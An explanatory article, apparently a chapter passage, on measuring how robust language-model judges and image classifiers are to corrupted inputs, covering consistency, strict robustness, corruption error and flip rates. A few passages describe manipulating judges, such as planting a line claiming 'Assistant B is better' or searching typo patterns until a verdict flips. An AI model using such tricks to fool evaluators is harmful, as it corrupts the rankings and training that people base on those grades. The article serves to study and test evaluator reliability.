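# Measuring how robust model judgements are to corrupted inputs, and what consistency metrics assume

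## What does it mean for a model's judgement to be robust?

A model makes a judgement when it labels a photograph, marks a message as acceptable or unacceptable, or picks the better of two answers to a question. The judgement is robust if it stays the same when the input changes in ways that don't affect which judgement is correct, such as fog in the photograph or spelling mistakes in the answers. Many of the standard methods for measuring robustness come from image classification. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of blur, noise, weather and digital damage to a well-known set of test images and measured how well classifiers performed on them. Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models that grade other language models' output, because developers use those grades to rank systems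 and train new ones.

Suppose an evaluator shows a language model two answers to the question of what temperature water boils at on the summit of Everest, and asks which is better. One answer gives about 70 °C and explains that the air pressure there is low. The other gives 100 °C, on the grounds that water's boiling point is constant. The model picks the 70-degree answer. The evaluator then adds typos to both answers, such as swapped and missing letters, but leaves the numbers unchanged and asks again. The model still picks the 70-degree answer.

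The model that chooses between the two answers is the *judge*, and its choice is the *judgement*, or verdict. We write the judge as a function $f$ and everything it receives, unaltered, as the *clean input* $x$, so $f(x)$ is the verdict on the clean input. A *corruption* $T$ (some papers call it a "perturbation") is a change to the input that should not change the correct verdict, and $f(T(x))$ is the verdict on the corrupted input. The *correct judgement* $y$ is the verdict a faultless judge would return on $x$, here the 70-degree answer. A verdict is a choice of answer regardless of position, so a judge that chooses the same answer after the two swap places has returned the same verdict.

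The correct judgement, $y$, has to come from outside the model, whether from known facts, human annotators, or how the test set was built. It is often unavailable, which is one reason so many tests leave $y$ out and compare the model's judgement of the corrupted input, $f(T(x))$, with its judgement of the original, $f(x)$.

### What a language model judges, and what a tester can corrupt

A language model acts as a judge when its prompt asks it to evaluate something. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setups, in which the model receives one item, a pair or a list and returns a score, a label or a ranking, sometimes with an explanation. The Everest case is a pairwise choice. The evaluator could instead have asked for a yes or no ("is this answer correct?"), or for a separate grade from 1 to 10 on each answer.

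Scoring and pairwise comparison are not interchangeable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models judge the same 29 pairs of answers in both formats. The average grades of the paired answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, yet the models still picked winners when asked to. A corruption that moves a grade by a fifth of a point might therefore go unnoticed in a scoring test but reverse the verdict in a pairwise one. A tester using scores also has to decide how far a score can move and still count as unchanged.

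An image classifier offers the tester one thing to corrupt, the image. A judge's prompt has several parts. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, write it as an instruction, a question and two responses, and the tester can attack any of them:

- The judged text can receive typos, padding, an angry tone or a fake citation.
- The two answers can trade places.
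- The instruction can gain a sentence such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better", or a different wording with the same meaning.

Some changes to the instructions add no meaning. For example, one test in *Jagged Judges* (2026) appends a random 64-character string to the judge's standing instructions. A judge that is robust to changes in one part of the prompt may not be robust to changes in another. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which judges check whether a response meets each of several constraints, therefore reports results separately for changes to the prompt and changes to the response.

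### Repeatability, consistency, robustness and validity

The second verdict on the Everest question invites several different compliments, and a judge can deserve one of them without deserving the next.

*Repeatability* means that the same input always produces the same verdict. Language models are often not fully repeatable because they normally draw each word at random from a probability distribution. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, re-ran its judge five times over 9,045 samples for each of three models, and between 86% and 90% of samples received the same score every time. If someone had added typos between the first and second runs, some of the remaining variation would have looked like an effect of the typos.

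A program that counts misspellings and picks the answer with fewer is perfectly repeatable, but its verdict on the Everest question depends on which answer received more typos. It therefore lacks *consistency*, which requires $f(T(x)) = f(x)$. Real judges can also be inconsistent, though to a lesser degree. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four models which of two people a passage singled out, if either, and ran the three open-weight models with random sampling switched off. When typos hit somewhat more than a quarter of the words, one of those three, Llama-3.1-8B, still changed 10.7% of its verdicts, while Gemma-4-12B changed 1.2% under the same conditions.

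A judge that picks the 100-degree answer both before and after the typos is consistent but wrong both times. *Robustness* in the strict sense requires the correct verdict both times, $f(x) = y$ and $f(T(x)) = y$. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) build this requirement into their robustness scores in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, arguing that a consistently wrong judge is no more fit for use than an unstable one. Every strictly robust verdict is also consistent, so the share of robust verdicts can't exceed the share of consistent ones. The difference between the two shares has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from a consistency score alone.

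Consistency is still useful when we can't tell whether a prediction is correct. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) deliberately ignore whether the original prediction was right. They give the example of an insurer whose model has turned a customer down. It may be hard to tell whether that decision was correct, but the insurer can check whether slightly different figures on the form would have led to the same outcome, which a rejected customer has good reason to care about. This check doesn't show that the model gets such cases right.

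*Validity* means that the verdict measures what it should. If the better answer is also the longer one in every item of the test set, a judge that always picks the longer answer will be right every time, and a few swapped letters will not change its verdicts. It will pass every test of repeatability, consistency and robustness that this test set allows, even though it measures only length.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested predictors that used only surface form on the same pairs that judges are given. These predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public test sets, compared with about half for guessing between two answers. The study also used edited scientific claims, where some edits altered the correct verdict and others did not. At settings where judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed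 it on only 31.9% of the edits that called for a change. A test with only harmless edits would have scored these judges highly and missed this failure.

Measurement theory in the social sciences has long separated reliability from validity. Chehbouni and colleagues adopt its account, in which random error shows up as different results from the same procedure and concerns reliability, while systematic error concerns validity. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use language models as judges, likewise ties validity to whether the scores can be interpreted in terms of the concept the judge should assess. Running the judge that favours length repeatedly would show that its verdicts are consistent, but not what they are based on.

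Robustness researchers have used their terms less carefully. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, define robustness as the degree to which output remains "stable or correct", which are different properties. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define robustness by the correct label but then explain it as the probability that the prediction "remains unchanged". These are equivalent only when the clean prediction was right. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses "reliability" for both accuracy and resistance to bias. The most confusing case is probably CALM, a benchmark of judge biases whose metrics Lukassen and colleagues adopt. Its "robustness rate" compares verdicts on clean and corrupted inputs, and its "consistency rate" compares verdicts when the same prompt is sent twice. Both names suggest a stronger property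 than the metric measures.

| Property | Condition on one item | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | two verdicts on the same $x$ agree | "consistency rate" (Lukassen and colleagues); "intra-judge consistency" (Yagubyan) |
| Consistency | $f(T(x)) = f(x)$ | "robustness rate" (Lukassen and colleagues); "perturbation robustness" (Hendrycks and Dietterich); "invariance" (Chen and colleagues) |
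| Robustness | $f(x) = y$ and $f(T(x)) = y$ | "both correct" (Li and colleagues) |
| Validity | no single item can settle it | "construct validity" (Chen and colleagues) |

Hendrycks and Dietterich use "corruption robustness" for a further quantity, accuracy on corrupted inputs, which depends only on whether $f(T(x)) = y$. A judge that picks the wrong 100-degree answer on the clean text but happens to pick the right one after typos are added gets full credit.

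### Average case and worst case

The evaluator in the Everest case scattered typos at random. An adversary would try thousands of typo patterns and keep whichever one made the judge pick the 100-degree answer. If 990 patterns out of 1,000 leave the correct verdict in place, the judge is 99% robust on average for this item, and in the worst case it is not robust at all. In symbols, with $\mathbb{1}$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

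$$\text{average case: } \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathbb{1}(f(T(x)) = y)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \min_{T}\, \mathbb{1}(f(T(x)) = y)$$

The average weights each corruption by how often the tester expects it to occur. The minimum ignores frequency and needs a limit on the size of the change, since an adversary could otherwise replace the whole text.

Scher and Trügler explain why worst-case robustness is a poor stand-in for average-case robustness. Adversarial methods look for the nearest input that changes the prediction, but the distance to that input does not measure how often ordinary accidents produce such a change. The damaging typos may require swapping particular letters in particular words, which a careless typist would not do. The two kinds of robustness tend to improve together, at least in image classifiers. Across 229 trained models, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial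 training usually raised average-case robustness too, often by more than methods designed for that purpose, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images. Training for average-case robustness gave no comparable protection against an adversary. Average-case robustness is the relevant measure for typos, fog and careless formatting, but it gives little assurance when someone stands to gain from fooling the judge.

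Freiesleben and Grote (2023, *Beyond generalization*) argue that robustness is always the stability of one thing under changes to another, within a limited range of changes and up to some tolerance. For the typo test of Ryu and colleagues, the claim might be that verdicts stay the same in at least 98% of cases when typos hit about a quarter of the words. Gemma-4-12B meets that standard and Llama-3.1-8B does not, but both would fail at 99%. This claim still concerns consistency rather than accuracy, because the test had no correct verdicts to compare with.

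A robustness score depends as much on the choice of items as on the choice of typos. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that a classifier's label can flip only if the corruption moves its scores far enough to close the *margin*, the gap between its top two scores on the clean input. If a language model's preferences work similarly, typos that would reverse a close comparison will often leave the answer to a lopsided one, such as 70 °C against 100 °C, unchanged. An evaluator can then raise or lower the overall score by changing the mix of lopsided and close comparisons.

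### What a consistency score takes for granted

Say the evaluator repeats the typo test on a thousand questions and finds 970 verdicts unchanged. To read that 97% as robustness, the evaluator must make five assumptions:

1. An unchanged verdict is a correct verdict, so that few of the 970 are the same mistake made twice.
2. The agreement exceeds what chance gives, which is not obvious if the judge returns one verdict nearly all the time or is highly accurate on both versions of the text.
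3. The typos caused the 30 changes, and sending the clean questions a second time would have produced few or none of them.
4. The correct judgement stayed the same on every question, as it would not have done if a typo had turned 70 °C into 700 °C.
5. One average represents all items and both directions of change, so that the 30 changes do not pile up on close calls or all favour the same kind of verdict.

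## How are corruption errors and flip rates calculated?

An evaluator who finds 970 of 1,000 verdicts unchanged after adding typos has tested one corruption at one strength, and can calculate the score with one division. Published scores usually take more steps, because testers apply many corruptions at several strengths and combine the results into a single number. Hendrycks and Dietterich devised the steps that later image research adopted. One set of their metrics counts wrong labels on corrupted images, and another counts changed labels, regardless of which label was right.

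### Corruption error

To count wrong labels, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the test photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Each of their 15 corruptions comes at five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted copies. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the share of images that classifier $f$ mislabels under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The *corruption error* adds up the five shares and divides the total by the same sum for a reference model, AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

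$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The division allows for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet mislabelled 56.5% of images after a change in brightness and 92.3% after impulse noise, which scatters stray coloured dots over the picture. A classifier that mislabels 50% in both cases gets a corruption error of 88% for brightness but only 54% for impulse noise, where 50% is the more impressive result. The average over all 15 corruptions is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE:

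$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}^f_c$$

AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, give the formula with an unspecified baseline in place of AlexNet, and Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do". This is true if every model in a comparison has the same baseline, but the choice of baseline determines how much each corruption counts. With AlexNet, an extra percentage point of error under brightness changes raises a classifier's score about 1.6 times as much as an extra point under impulse noise. Another baseline could therefore reverse the ranking of two classifiers with different strengths.

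A classifier can earn a good mCE simply by being good at labelling photographs in general. *Relative corruption error* tries to remove that advantage by subtracting each model's error on clean images, and relative mCE is its average over the 15 corruptions:

$$\text{Relative } \mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

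The two measures can rank the same models in opposite order. In this invented example with a single corruption, the corrupted error is already an average over severities:

| Model | Clean error | Corrupted error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 50% | 50/80 = 62.5% | 26/37 = 70% |
| B | 40% | 55% | 55/80 = 69% | 15/37 = 41% |
| Reference | 43% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

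For choosing a classifier to use on foggy roads, the relevant measure is corruption error, which shows that A makes fewer mistakes in fog. Relative corruption error measures how much accuracy a classifier loses in fog, and here B does better, losing 15 points to A's 26. A is still the better choice, because it makes fewer mistakes on both clean and foggy images, and therefore on any mixture of the two. B loses less partly because its accuracy on clean images was lower to begin with. A classifier that gives every photograph the same label has the same error with and without fog, so its relative corruption error is zero, apparently a perfect score.

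The relative measure is more useful for working out where an improvement came from. The scores below are out of date, but they show how the measures behave. The last row comes from *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019), which tested classifiers trained on about a billion Instagram images. The other rows are from Hendrycks and Dietterich.

| Classifier | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) | Mean flip rate (%) |
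|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| Largest Instagram-trained ResNeXt | 14.6 | 45.7 | 61.8 | 27.8 |

ResNet-50 beats the smaller ResNet-18 on mCE but is slightly worse on relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from results like this that better accuracy explained most of the apparent gain in robustness between AlexNet and the ResNets. DenseNet-121, however, makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but does better on both corruption measures.

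Relative mCE can also be skewed by a corruption that affects AlexNet relatively little, because it divides by the increase in AlexNet's error. JPEG compression raised that error by only 17.2 percentage points, against 48.8 for impulse noise, so the same increase in another model's error counts for more on JPEG. SqueezeNet, a compact network, scored 229% on JPEG. Without that corruption, its relative mCE would be about 110% instead of 118%.

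### Flip probability and mean flip rate

The change in error rate gives only a lower bound on how many labels changed. Model A's error rose by 26 points, so at least 26% of its labels changed. The true share could be far higher, since some images may have gone from wrong to right or from one wrong label to another.

To count changes directly, Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second test set, ImageNet-P, from ten kinds of gradual change. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames in which it slowly brightens, say, or slides sideways one pixel at a time. The *flip probability* is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different labels. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, with $x^{(i)}_j$ as frame $j$ of sequence $i$:

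$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x^{(i)}_j) \neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big)$$

For noise sequences, the calculation compares each noisy frame with the clean first frame instead of the previous frame, replacing $x^{(i)}_{j-1}$ with $x^{(i)}_1$. This is because each noisy frame is a separate corruption of the clean photograph.

Comparing each frame with the previous one measures how often the label changes, while comparing it with the clean frame measures how often the label differs from the original. Suppose a sequence has 31 frames, and the label switches from "toucan" to "pelican" at frame 17 and stays there. The first method counts one flip in 30 comparisons, and the second counts 15. If the label instead alternates at every frame, the first method counts 30 flips and the second still counts 15. Tests of language-model judges normally compare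 each judgement with the one made on the clean input.

In this benchmark, the *flip rate* is again the model's result divided by AlexNet's, $\mathrm{FR}^f_p = \mathrm{FP}^f_p / \mathrm{FP}^{\text{AlexNet}}_p$. Its average over the ten kinds of change is the *mean flip rate*, or mFR. When an object grew or shrank in the picture, ResNet-18 changed its label in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames and AlexNet in 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate is 66%.

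ResNet-50's mean flip rate of 58% is relative to AlexNet, so it does not mean that 58% of its labels changed. Multiplying its ten flip rates by AlexNet's flip probabilities and averaging gives about 8%. Conventions can vary even within one study. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) divides by AlexNet's results on ImageNet but reports raw error rates and mean flip probabilities on CIFAR, which has much smaller images. For language-model judges, "flip rate" normally means the share of verdicts that changed, with no reference model, and the term is used that way below.

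### Agreement under corruption

For a judge $f$, a corruption $T$ and $N$ items, *agreement under corruption* $A_T$ and the flip rate $F_T$ are:

$$A_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(f(T(x_i)) = f(x_i)\big) \qquad\qquad F_T = 1 - A_T$$

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, whose robustness rate is this same measure, and used that rate for nine of its twelve bias tests. Ryu and colleagues explain that a judge's verdict should be compared with its own clean verdict, not another judge's, because judges lean in different directions even on clean text and a shared reference would count those differences as flips.

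If the judge replies with a position, an evaluator who swaps the order of two answers must translate each "first" or "second" into the answer it refers to before comparing the replies. Ties stay as they are. Without this translation, a judge that always replies "first" would show 100% agreement, although it reverses its preference on every item, and a judge that ignored position completely would show 0%.

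For scores, *agreement* can mean exactly the same score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for judges, applies this standard to layout changes and paraphrases. Agreement can also mean a score within a tolerance band, $|f(T(x)) - f(x)| \le \delta$, with $\delta$ fixed in advance. Other testers report the mean shift, the average of $f(T(x)) - f(x)$.

These choices can give very different results. If typos raise half of a judge's grades by one point and lower the other half by one point, the mean shift is zero, exact agreement is 0%, and agreement within one point is 100%. The mean shift shows whether typos lower grades overall, but not whether individual grades are stable. Where grades feed a decision, such as a pass mark of 7, the tolerance band can also mislead, because a drop from 7 to 6 counts as agreement even though the answer now fails. The evaluator is then better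 off converting both grades to pass or fail and counting flips. Ye and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by using pairwise choices for ten of their twelve tests, on the grounds that context easily sways a judge's scores when it has no reference answer.

### What an average over corruptions hides

Say each of five corruptions flips 4% of a judge's verdicts. The mean flip rate is 4%, and it would be 4% whether the same verdicts flipped every time or different ones did. Three invented judges with the same mean show how much this matters:

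| Judge | Flips under the five corruptions | Mean flip rate | Worst corruption | Items that survive all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4% each, always the same items | 4% | 4% | 96% |
| Q | 4% each, different items every time | 4% | 4% | 80% |
| R | 20% under one, none under the others | 4% | 20% | 80% |

One in five of judge Q's verdicts depends on something that should not matter, which is five times the mean flip rate. Judge R has a single weakness, which averaging makes look smaller.

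The mean flip rate is the share of verdicts expected to flip if all five corruptions are equally common. When one corruption might dominate in practice, as informal spelling would on a teenage forum, the flip rate under the worst corruption is more relevant. The share of verdicts that survive all five corruptions comes closest to an adversarial worst case, because each item faces whichever tested corruption hurts it most. Adding corruptions can lower this share but never raise it, so comparing it between a test with five corruptions and one with fifteen is unfair.

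An evaluator who has only the separate flip rates can't calculate the share of items that flip at least once, but can put limits on it. It is at least as large as the highest flip rate and no larger than the sum of them all:

$$\max_k F_{T_k} \;\le\; \text{share flipped at least once} \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_k F_{T_k}\Big)$$

Ryu and colleagues report flip rates for four judges under five kinds of noise: typos, informal spelling, a colloquial variant of it, missing punctuation, and a combination. Applying the limits to their figures gives:

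| Judge | Mean flip rate | Worst corruption | Flipped at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% to 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.1% to 9.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% to 21.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% to 49.9% |

The judges rank in the same order by mean and by worst corruption. The last column is much less certain. Llama-3.1-8B might change anywhere from one verdict in eight to nearly one in two, and GPT-5.4 might even do worse than Qwen3-8B. The true values are probably nearer the lower limits, because the combined noise reuses rules from the other kinds and the same close calls are likely to flip under several of them. Confirming this would require the verdicts on individual items.

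An equal-weight average also depends on which corruptions the tester included. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average over corruptions weighted by their real-world frequencies, but mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally. Four of the 15 are blurs, and only one is a change in brightness. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that this makes ImageNet-C unbalanced, because its score tracks robustness to blur more closely than robustness to brightness, and there is no good reason to value blur more.

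The five kinds of text noise overlap in the same way. The colloquial variant differs from informal spelling only in the word it adds at the end of a sentence, and the combined noise also includes informal spelling, so three of the five tests share most of their informal spelling changes. Averaging over only typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation would lower Llama-3.1-8B's mean flip rate from 10.0% to 8.5%.

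An average across very different corruptions may describe none of them. Lukassen and colleagues tested language-model judges from 2026 and found median agreement of 98% when one answer was made longer, but 65% when its emotional tone was changed. Their fallacy test can't be averaged directly with these results, because it adds faulty reasoning to an answer. A judge should change its verdict in response, so high agreement is a bad sign.

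### Are severities comparable?

Averaging over severities, or over several corruptions at the same severity, assumes that a given level means roughly the same thing each time, which isn't true of ImageNet-C. For CLIP, a model that links images with text, *SwordBench* (2026) found that Gaussian noise visibly lowered accuracy from severity 3, but the closely related shot noise did so only from severity 4. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object altogether. An error on such an image is weak evidence about robustness, since a person might not be able to label it either.

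Text corruption has no agreed severity scale. Testers often set a probability that each word or character changes, but in the test by Ryu and colleagues, the same setting altered between 16% and 47% of the tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the kind of noise. Some of the extra damage from combined noise may therefore come from changing more of the text. Counting altered text does not fully solve the problem, because one extra zero in a temperature can matter more than twenty misspellings.

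Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rate a change by what it does to the argument for an answer. They wanted to know whether models' explanations match their behaviour, so their models answered multiple-choice questions and did not act as judges, but the flip-rate calculation is the same. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, inserted mistakes either into the question or into one step of the written reasoning that had led to the original answer. The strength scale runs from 0 to 3:

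- **0:** the meaning stays the same, or the change does not interfere with the reasoning.
- **1:** the change might interfere slightly, but support for the answer remains.
- **2:** the change clearly weakens or removes support for an answer.
- **3:** the change shifts support to another answer on the list.

On this scale, calling bacon a vegetable is a weak change if the question is what happens to bacon on a hot stove, even though it completely changes the word's meaning.

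Gemini 3 Flash assigned the ratings, given the original question and reasoning and a worked example for each level. On 80 changes of each type, its ratings correlated with a human annotator's at about 0.89. A standard measure of distance in meaning between two texts had a correlation close to zero, presumably because it doesn't use the question.

Le and colleagues then calculated a separate flip rate for each strength $s$, where $s_i$ is the rating of change $i$, and $y_i$ and $y_i'$ are the answers before and after it:

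$$\mathrm{FR}(s) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(s_i = s \text{ and } y_i' \neq y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(s_i = s)}$$

Across four small open-weight models and four sets of questions, flip rates generally rose with the strength of the change. This is partly expected, because a strong change is defined as one that should alter the answer. Only level 0 clearly counts as corruption. At that level, the models did poorly when the change was in the question, often flipping more than 20% of their answers. In one case, the edit changed one litre of iron nails to two. The feathers still weighed less than the nails, but the model switched to saying they weighed more.

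Changes to the reasoning had much less effect than changes to the question. They flipped almost no answers at level 0 and usually flipped fewer at higher levels too. For Llama-3-8B on a set of science questions, the strongest changes to the question flipped 84% of answers, while the strongest changes to the reasoning flipped 29%. The same rating therefore did not mean the same effect for both types of change. One likely reason is that when a reasoning step is false, the model can still rely on the original question and several sound steps. Le and colleagues recommend comparing models only under the same type of change. The 29% would then count as low if other models flipped more often under changes to the reasoning, regardless of the rate for changes to the question.

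Calculating a separate flip rate for each strength of change also avoids a misleading total. In the existing test sets of altered reasoning that were rated for strength, more than half of the changes were at level 0 or 1, and for most models fewer than 10% were at level 3. A low overall flip rate on those sets could mean that most of the changes gave the model no reason to change its answer.

All of this relies on ratings from one model, Gemini, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes rates a level 2 change as level 3. People also struggle with the middle of the scale. When a second annotator rated a small sample of changes to the reasoning, agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.83 for changes at the two ends of the scale but only 0.19 at levels 1 and 2. The flip rates at levels 0 and 3 are therefore easier to interpret than the slope between them, though the flip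 rate for strong changes to reasoning comes from few examples. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also relies on one model, because it uses those errors to measure how severe a corruption is.

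## Does an unchanged judgement mean a correct one?

An evaluator who knows the correct judgement for each item can count how many unchanged judgements are right and how many are wrong.

### Four outcomes for one item

When a verdict has only two values, such as the 70-degree or the 100-degree answer, every item falls into one of four cells. Each letter is the share of the test set in its cell, so the letters add up to 1.

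| | Right on corrupted input | Wrong on corrupted input |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on clean input** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Wrong on clean input** | $c$ | $d$ |

Accuracy is $a + b$ on the clean inputs and $a + c$ on the corrupted ones. The other scores follow:

$$A_T = a + d \qquad F_T = b + c \qquad \text{accuracy drop} = b - c \qquad \text{strict robustness} = a$$

Agreement adds $a$ and $d$ together, although they are the best and worst things a judge can do with an item. The accuracy drop has a different weakness, because $b$ and $c$ cancel. Three invented judges, each tested on a thousand questions, show both problems:

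| Judge | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Agreement | Accuracy drop | Strict robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 950 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 97% | 0 | 95% |
| L | 600 | 15 | 15 | 370 | 97% | 0 | 60% |
| M | 700 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80% | 0 | 70% |

K and L have the same agreement and the same accuracy drop, but L gives the same wrong verdict with and without typos on more than a third of the questions. M is as accurate with typos as without them, even though the typos changed 200 of its verdicts.

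With more than two options, a judge can also be wrong in two different ways. An image classifier might call a toucan a pelican in the clean photograph and a hornbill in the foggy one, and a judge that may declare a tie has three options. Cell $d$ then splits into $d_{\text{same}}$, the same wrong verdict twice, and $d_{\text{diff}}$, two different wrong verdicts:

$$A_T = a + d_{\text{same}} \qquad F_T = b + c + d_{\text{diff}}$$

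Only $d_{\text{same}}$ is *stable error*. It can be a large part of all error even when there are many ways to be wrong. Zhang and Gondara (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two families of frontier models on four sets of financial questions, some multiple-choice and some free-form, and measured consistency in ten ways. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and 77.7% of those were identical under every variant of the question, so nearly half of all wrong answers were completely stable. These models were answering questions, not judging other models' answers, but a filter that accepts consistent output would let through the same kind of mistake in either case.

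### Natural error and boundary error

Research on adversarial attacks uses a breakdown similar to the one in this table. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's *robust error* into *natural error* and *boundary error*. Robust error is the share of inputs for which the classifier mislabels either the input itself or some point within a small distance $\epsilon$ of it. Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong when they are unchanged. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary.

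$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

If the only change allowed is a single corruption, natural error is $c + d$ and boundary error is $b$. Robust error is their sum, $b + c + d$, or $1 - a$. Strict robustness is one minus robust error, which equals $a$, so cases in cell $c$ do not count towards it.

The 2019 paper includes a small example in which the more stable classifier is the less accurate one. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width $\epsilon$, labelled alternately negative and positive. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within $\epsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere never changes its label and is wrong half the time. Its robust error is therefore 50%, compared with 100% for the perfect classifier. This is partly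 an artefact, since a step into the next stripe changes the correct label too, but the definition still scores the classifier against the old one. In the four-cell table, though, the constant classifier has $a = d = 0.5$ and perfect agreement under any corruption.

The same issue affects training. The paper's method, TRADES, minimises the sum of two terms. The first compares the classifier's output with the correct label. The second compares its output on the altered input with its output on the original, without using the correct label. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that this second term pulls the two outputs together whether or not the original output was correct. In the striped example, increasing the weight on the second term leads towards the constant classifier. A later method, MART, therefore treats correctly and incorrectly classified examples differently.

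### Stable errors in language-model judges

Li and colleagues measured both agreement and strict robustness for seven language-model judges. Of their six benchmarks, the most useful here is one they built from 2,092 questions with known answers. For each question, GPT-4o expanded the correct answer and then wrote a flawed one with a single planted error, such as an invented fact, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing exception. Each pair has a plain version, a version in a more polished style, and one in which the flawed answer is about twice as long. The judges saw every version in both orders and had to choose one answer, so the four-cell table applies directly.

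The table below gives the results of swapping the order. The last column is the judge's error rate averaged over the two orders. It equals the stable errors plus half of the flips, because a judge that flips between two options is wrong in exactly one order.

| Judge | Consistent (%) | Strictly robust (%) | Stable error (%) | Mean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 1.6 | 3.15 |
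| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.7 | 90.6 | 3.1 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7 | 88.0 | 5.7 | 8.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5 | 86.5 | 6.0 | 9.75 |
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 72.9 | 14.4 | 20.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0 | 71.3 | 11.7 | 20.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9 | 61.0 | 19.9 | 29.45 |

GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict on 80.9% of pairs, but about a quarter of those unchanged verdicts were wrong, compared with about one in sixty for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were equally consistent, but Gemini had nearly twice as many unchanged verdicts that were wrong.

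Many of GPT-4o-mini's stable errors probably come from its preference for long answers. When the flawed answer was doubled in length, GPT-4o-mini changed 41.4% of its verdicts. It was right about 86% of the time on the plain pairs alone, averaged over both orders, compared with 71% over all three versions. Swapping the order does not reveal this preference, because an answer chosen for its length will be chosen in either position.

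Stable errors also become more common when the items are harder, even for a strong judge. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rework 139 pairs so that the better answer had a minor flaw and the worse one included extra true statements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strictly robust to order on 71.2% of these pairs, and its accuracy of 76.3% implies that it was consistent on about 90%. It therefore made the same mistake in both orders on nearly a fifth of the pairs. Its consistency was about 7 points lower than on the full test set, while its strict robustness was 24 points lower. The exact figures are uncertain with so few pairs, but an evaluator measuring only consistency would have missed most of the decline.

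The choice of measure can also change which judge looks better. When the answers were rewritten in a more polished style, GPT-4o kept 95.5% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 95.1%. If we count only verdicts that were right both times, Sonnet scores higher, with 93.7% to GPT-4o's 90.3%.

### Does strict robustness mix accuracy with stability?

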